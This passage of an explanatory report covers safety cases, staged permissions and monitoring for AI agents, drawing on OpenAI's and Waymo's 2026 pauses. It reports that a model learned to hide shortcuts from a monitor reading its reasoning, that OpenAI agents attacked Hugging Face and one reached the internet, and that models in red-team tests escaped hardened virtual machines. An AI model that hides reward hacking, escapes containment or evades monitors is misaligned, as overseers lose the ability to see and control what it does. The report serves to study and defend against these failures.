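Leveson argues that safety cases encourage this bias, since people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. One remedy is to have somebody argue the opposite, as OpenAI does with its dissent reports. Some AI researchers have proposed writing a full "risk case" to argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. A dissent report is more modest and seems worth having, as long as those who wrote the safety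 case must answer each point and the assessor reads both the report and the answers.

### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it for signs of cheating. The company might therefore cite as evidence thousands of transcripts in which the agent never wrote about skipping a safety check.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, contains a strong defeater for this kind of evidence. Google examined a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model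 did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone judging the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as a reason why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and wasn't used in any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

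The server agent may not take shortcuts, but the absence of any mention of them in its reasoning is poor evidence of that unless the company knows how the developer trained the model. The developer could help by disclosing whether training penalized the reasoning, directly or indirectly. The company should also check what the agent did, for example by comparing the database logs with the list of checks the agent was supposed to run. If the reasoning does mention a shortcut, that is still useful evidence against the agent.

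### A checklist for assessors

1. Does the claim include a number, a period and an operating domain?
2. Does the evidence come from the same versions of the model, tools and safeguards that the company will use? If not, why should the results carry over?
3. How likely would each piece of evidence be if the claim were false?
4. Which figure would overturn the conclusion if it were wrong, and who measured it?
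5. What data, software, suppliers and people do the safeguards have in common?
6. Has the author counted any safeguard twice?
7. Does any of the evidence depend on what the agent writes about its own actions?
8. Who looked for defeaters, and would that person have lost anything by finding one?
9. Which defeaters remain, and who has accepted the risk by name?
10. What measurement would show that the case no longer holds, and who would then have to stop the agent?

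For the invented agent, the fourth question leads to the 86%. An assessor with little time should probably start there, since a long case may contain hundreds of accurate statements that don't affect the result.

### The objection that safety cases are paperwork

Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only approve a decision somebody has already made. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, citing the Nimrod review as an example. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

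Research has not settled whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Buhl and colleagues likewise report little empirical evidence, although most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners may be right, but they have also invested years in the method. Better evidence is hard to get because major accidents are rare and governments tend to introduce safety cases alongside other reforms after a disaster.

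Recent events at OpenAI support the view that documents can't replace a willingness to listen. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed executives months before the July 2026 break-in to warn that the company's security was inadequate. Executives told them that testing had to go ahead quickly so the models would come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, has since resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture, not a missing rule.

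A dissent report would at least have formally recorded the two employees' warning and required an answer. It couldn't have forced the executives to take the warning seriously, but a head of safety with a veto could have stopped the tests.

The server agent's one-page case shows that a plausible set of safeguards misses its target by a factor of nearly four. That finding is well worth a day or two of work. A case of several hundred pages takes far more work and is easier to approve without reading. Companies could test whether their assessors read such cases closely by planting a known flaw in some of them, such as a test result from the wrong version of the model, and counting how many assessors notice it.

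## Granting, widening and withdrawing permission

A safety case covers one version of a system at one point in time, but the system and its work keep changing. An organisation can allow for this by granting permission in stages and deciding in advance what would lead it to reverse each stage.

### Four stages

An agent can start in shadow mode, where it proposes actions but engineers do the work. The engineers should choose their own action before they see the agent's proposal, because automation bias would otherwise make them miss some of its mistakes. Next, the agent acts with a person's approval. It then acts alone on a small share of the work, and finally on a wider domain.

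For the invented agent's irreversible actions, the stages might look like this, with the interlock in place throughout:

| Stage | Who decides to start it | Evidence they need | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Head of engineering | The agent does routine jobs correctly on copies of the systems | Any attempt to act instead of proposing |
| Acting with approval | Head of engineering and the database owners | Enough clean proposals to meet the required error rate | Four or more harmful requests in a month |
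| Acting alone on 5% of the actions | A senior manager who doesn't run the agent, after an independent assessment | A convincing safety case and a passed halt drill | A serious case, a failed drill or too many blocked requests |
| Acting alone on a wider domain | The same manager | A clean record on the 5%, plus new trials for each kind of action added | The same events, though the agent may lose only the kind of action affected |

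Shadow running can't reveal every fault. The agent's proposals have no effect, so it always continues from what the engineers did and never from its own mistakes. An agent that turns a small error into a large one could look fine until it starts acting.

Letting the agent act alone on a small share of actions limits the damage but produces evidence slowly. At 10 irreversible actions a day, the agent would need six years to complete 21,900. The company should therefore keep running it in shadow on the other 190. It should also choose the 10 at random from the permitted kinds of action, because a clean record on easy deletions is poor evidence about difficult ones.

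### The invented agent's 30 days in shadow

The agent's first version proposes 6,000 irreversible actions in 30 days, of which about 6 are harmful. With an interlock that stops 99% of harmful actions, the company can accept at most 1 harmful proposal in 7,300, or about 0.8 in 30 days. An agent at this limit would make six or more harmful proposals in only about one month in 5,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the first version's result.

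Requiring approval wouldn't be enough, because reviewers who caught half the harmful requests would still leave nearly four serious cases a decade. The company therefore refuses permission.

The decision would look less clear if the engineers recognised only three of the six proposals as harmful. An agent at the limit would make three or more harmful proposals in about 5% of months, and a manager in a hurry might attribute the three to bad luck.

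A month in shadow mode can justify refusing permission but is too short to justify granting it. By the rule of three, even 6,000 error-free proposals would show only that the error rate is below 1 in 2,000. An improved version would need 21,900 error-free proposals, which would take about 110 days.

The developer may replace the model before then. If it did so after 90 days, the company would have 18,000 clean proposals, enough to show an error rate below 1 in 6,000 but not below 1 in 7,300. The company would then have to restart the count with the new model.

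The company could ask the developer to keep the old version available, or run trials faster on copies of its systems. It could also improve the interlock. If the interlock stopped 99.9% of harmful actions, the agent's error rate would only have to be below 1 in 730, which would take 2,190 clean proposals, or 11 days, to show. Showing that the interlock is that good would take about 3,000 harmful test requests without a miss, which a program could send to a test copy. The company would then rely more on the interlock, so any weakness it shared with the agent, such as a wrong retirement list, would matter more.

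### Permission that shrinks when evidence stops applying

An ordinary access permission stays in force until someone cancels it. In assurance-conditioned authorisation, which Shajari proposed in November 2026, software recalculates a permission when something that permission depends on changes.

The organisation first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to current conditions. The software works out which safety claims this evidence supports, and the organisation's policy turns those claims into a permission no wider than the ceiling.

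Suppose the invented company has never tested its agent during an outage. When an outage begins, the test results are still valid for the conditions tested but don't apply to the current ones, so the software withdraws permission for irreversible actions until the outage ends. This works only if someone has recorded that the results don't cover outages.

A permission can also change between approval and action. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent's order is authorised under version 41 of the agent's permission and waits in a queue. New evidence then leads to tighter limits, which create version 42. The software that controls execution rejects the order, which needs fresh authorisation. The invented agent's deletions wait 24 hours, so the interlock should check just before each deletion that the permission has not changed.

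Shajari tested the scheme only on a trading agent with a simulated broker. The software followed its rules and rejected outdated orders, but the tests don't show that the rules prevent harm or that the scheme would work for servers. Shajari also warns that writing a requirement into the system doesn't guarantee protection if nobody can reliably observe or enforce it.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent operates at a given level and no higher. The certifier, which could be a government institute, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, would run its own private tests. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

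Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, could invalidate the certificate because the agent might need approval in new situations. The developer would then have to apply again, although a minor update could get a faster review.

The 2025 paper reports no trial of these certificates and only sketches its method for measuring autonomy. A certificate would also leave out much of what the hypothetical company needs to know. An agent that always asks before deleting a database could qualify for level 4, where the user is an approver, even if many of the actions it proposed were harmful.

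### Changes that should void a permission

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may make different mistakes or find ways around the interlock | Return irreversible actions to shadow |
| New tool | It may allow actions that nobody has tested | Block the tool until engineers have analysed its hazards and tested it |
| New users | Their instructions may be vaguer, or hostile | Require approval for their requests until trials have covered them |
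| Incident | A claim in the safety case may be false | Suspend the affected actions until engineers have found the cause and tested the repair |

A sensible default is that a change voids a permission unless a named person explains why the evidence still applies. For a spelling correction in a prompt, the explanation might take minutes. Without this exception, every small change would void every permission, and the agent might never leave shadow mode.

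Shajari points out that an agent can rewrite its own prompt, skills or memory while keeping the same name and passwords, so a permission shouldn't automatically remain valid after such a change.

Other changes, such as a slow shift in the kinds of request users make, are too gradual to trigger a review. Zeltser's table therefore gives each permission an expiry date as well as a list of events that reopen the decision. Security teams already set expiry dates when they grant exceptions to their policies.

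### California's freeway ban on Waymo

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways but let them continue on city streets. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the restriction applies to both the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits.

Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

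Waymo says the construction-zone incident caused no collisions or injuries, but the DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered areas where people were working. Acting on near misses makes sense here, since waiting for crash statistics would mean waiting for someone to get hurt. Waymo's good safety record doesn't rule out such a hazard, because its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

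KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents on 18 May had already led to restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV's new, stricter restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action.

This puts the burden of proof on Waymo but doesn't specify how much proof is enough. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a wrong entry. It can't collect these through driverless testing on California freeways, so it would probably have to use closed courses, simulation or cars with a driver.

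Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covers only California. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in the state. The wider pause is reasonable if the cars use similar software everywhere, because a fault found in California could also appear in Phoenix.

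### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has also withdrawn permission from one of its own models. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which some OpenAI staff had been using. OpenAI paused access after the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had missed. The company wrote new tests based on the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it.

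OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged those the safeguards missed to be low in severity, and it restored limited access. However, the replays are fairly weak evidence because they didn't always reproduce the original behaviour.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it identified the Hugging Face attackers as its own agents. Evidence that staff could safely use one model again gave little assurance about those agents, because they had been running in security tests.

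After the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra and was pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

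On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's largest planned runs remained on hold while smaller runs continued. The company wanted the smaller runs to test its safeguards and provide more evidence that the models behaved as intended, but it gave no figure for how much evidence would be enough.

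OpenAI set a more specific condition for ending its September pause. After an agent reached the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had done more red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers). OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, which proved wrong, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, which it did.

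The pause ended on 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had added blocks in two independent layers, so a single mistake should no longer be enough to let a model out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet, which is a good reason to repeat such tests after work resumes.

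OpenAI set the conditions for its own pauses and decided when it had met them. Waymo has to convince a regulator.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI's November 2026 rules require a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage. 日本時事新聞 summarises the safeguards that matter most at each one:

| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
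| Staff use | Ordinary work outside the sandbox | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Use by people and organisations generally | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The November rules also let any employee propose that the company disclose an incident, and the advisory group settles any disagreement.

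When OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use, it could reduce the risk by starting with limited access, as it did when it restored the long-running model.

### The costs of waiting and of acting too early

At $5 an approval, keeping a person involved in the invented agent's 200 irreversible actions a day for 110 days would cost $110,000. Suppose the company skipped that period, and the improved version turned out to be no better than the first. The agent would attempt about 22 harmful actions in 110 days:

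| Safeguard | Serious cases, on average | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | $2.2 million |
| Interlock that stops 99% | 0.22 | $22,000 |

With a working interlock, granting permission early would be cheaper on average, even for a bad agent, but the company would still miss its target of one serious case in ten years. If reviewers catch half of the harmful requests that get past the interlock, paying them makes financial sense only if a serious case costs more than $1 million. The company should check whether its $100,000 figure for that cost omits anything, such as customers who leave after losing their data.

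Engineers also make mistakes. If they made a harmful error once in 2,000 irreversible actions, they would make 11 in 110 days, while an agent at its limit of 1 in 7,300 would make 3. Making a good agent wait would then lead to about 8 more harmful attempts, although the interlock should stop nearly all of them. Similarly, some Waymo passengers probably switched to cars with human drivers, and nobody has shown whether that made them safer on freeways.

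OpenAI says its stricter security has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors.

Long waits also tempt people to bypass the process. Engineers who can't use the approved agent for months may give the work to one that nobody has tested.

The company can reduce this pressure by deciding on each kind of action separately. It doesn't need to wait for 110 clean days before allowing the agent's 9,800 reversible actions a day, because engineers can correct the mistakes. Thirty days in shadow would produce 294,000 proposals for these actions, enough to reveal the common errors. If the company then let the agent take them alone, only 2% of its work would still be waiting for permission.
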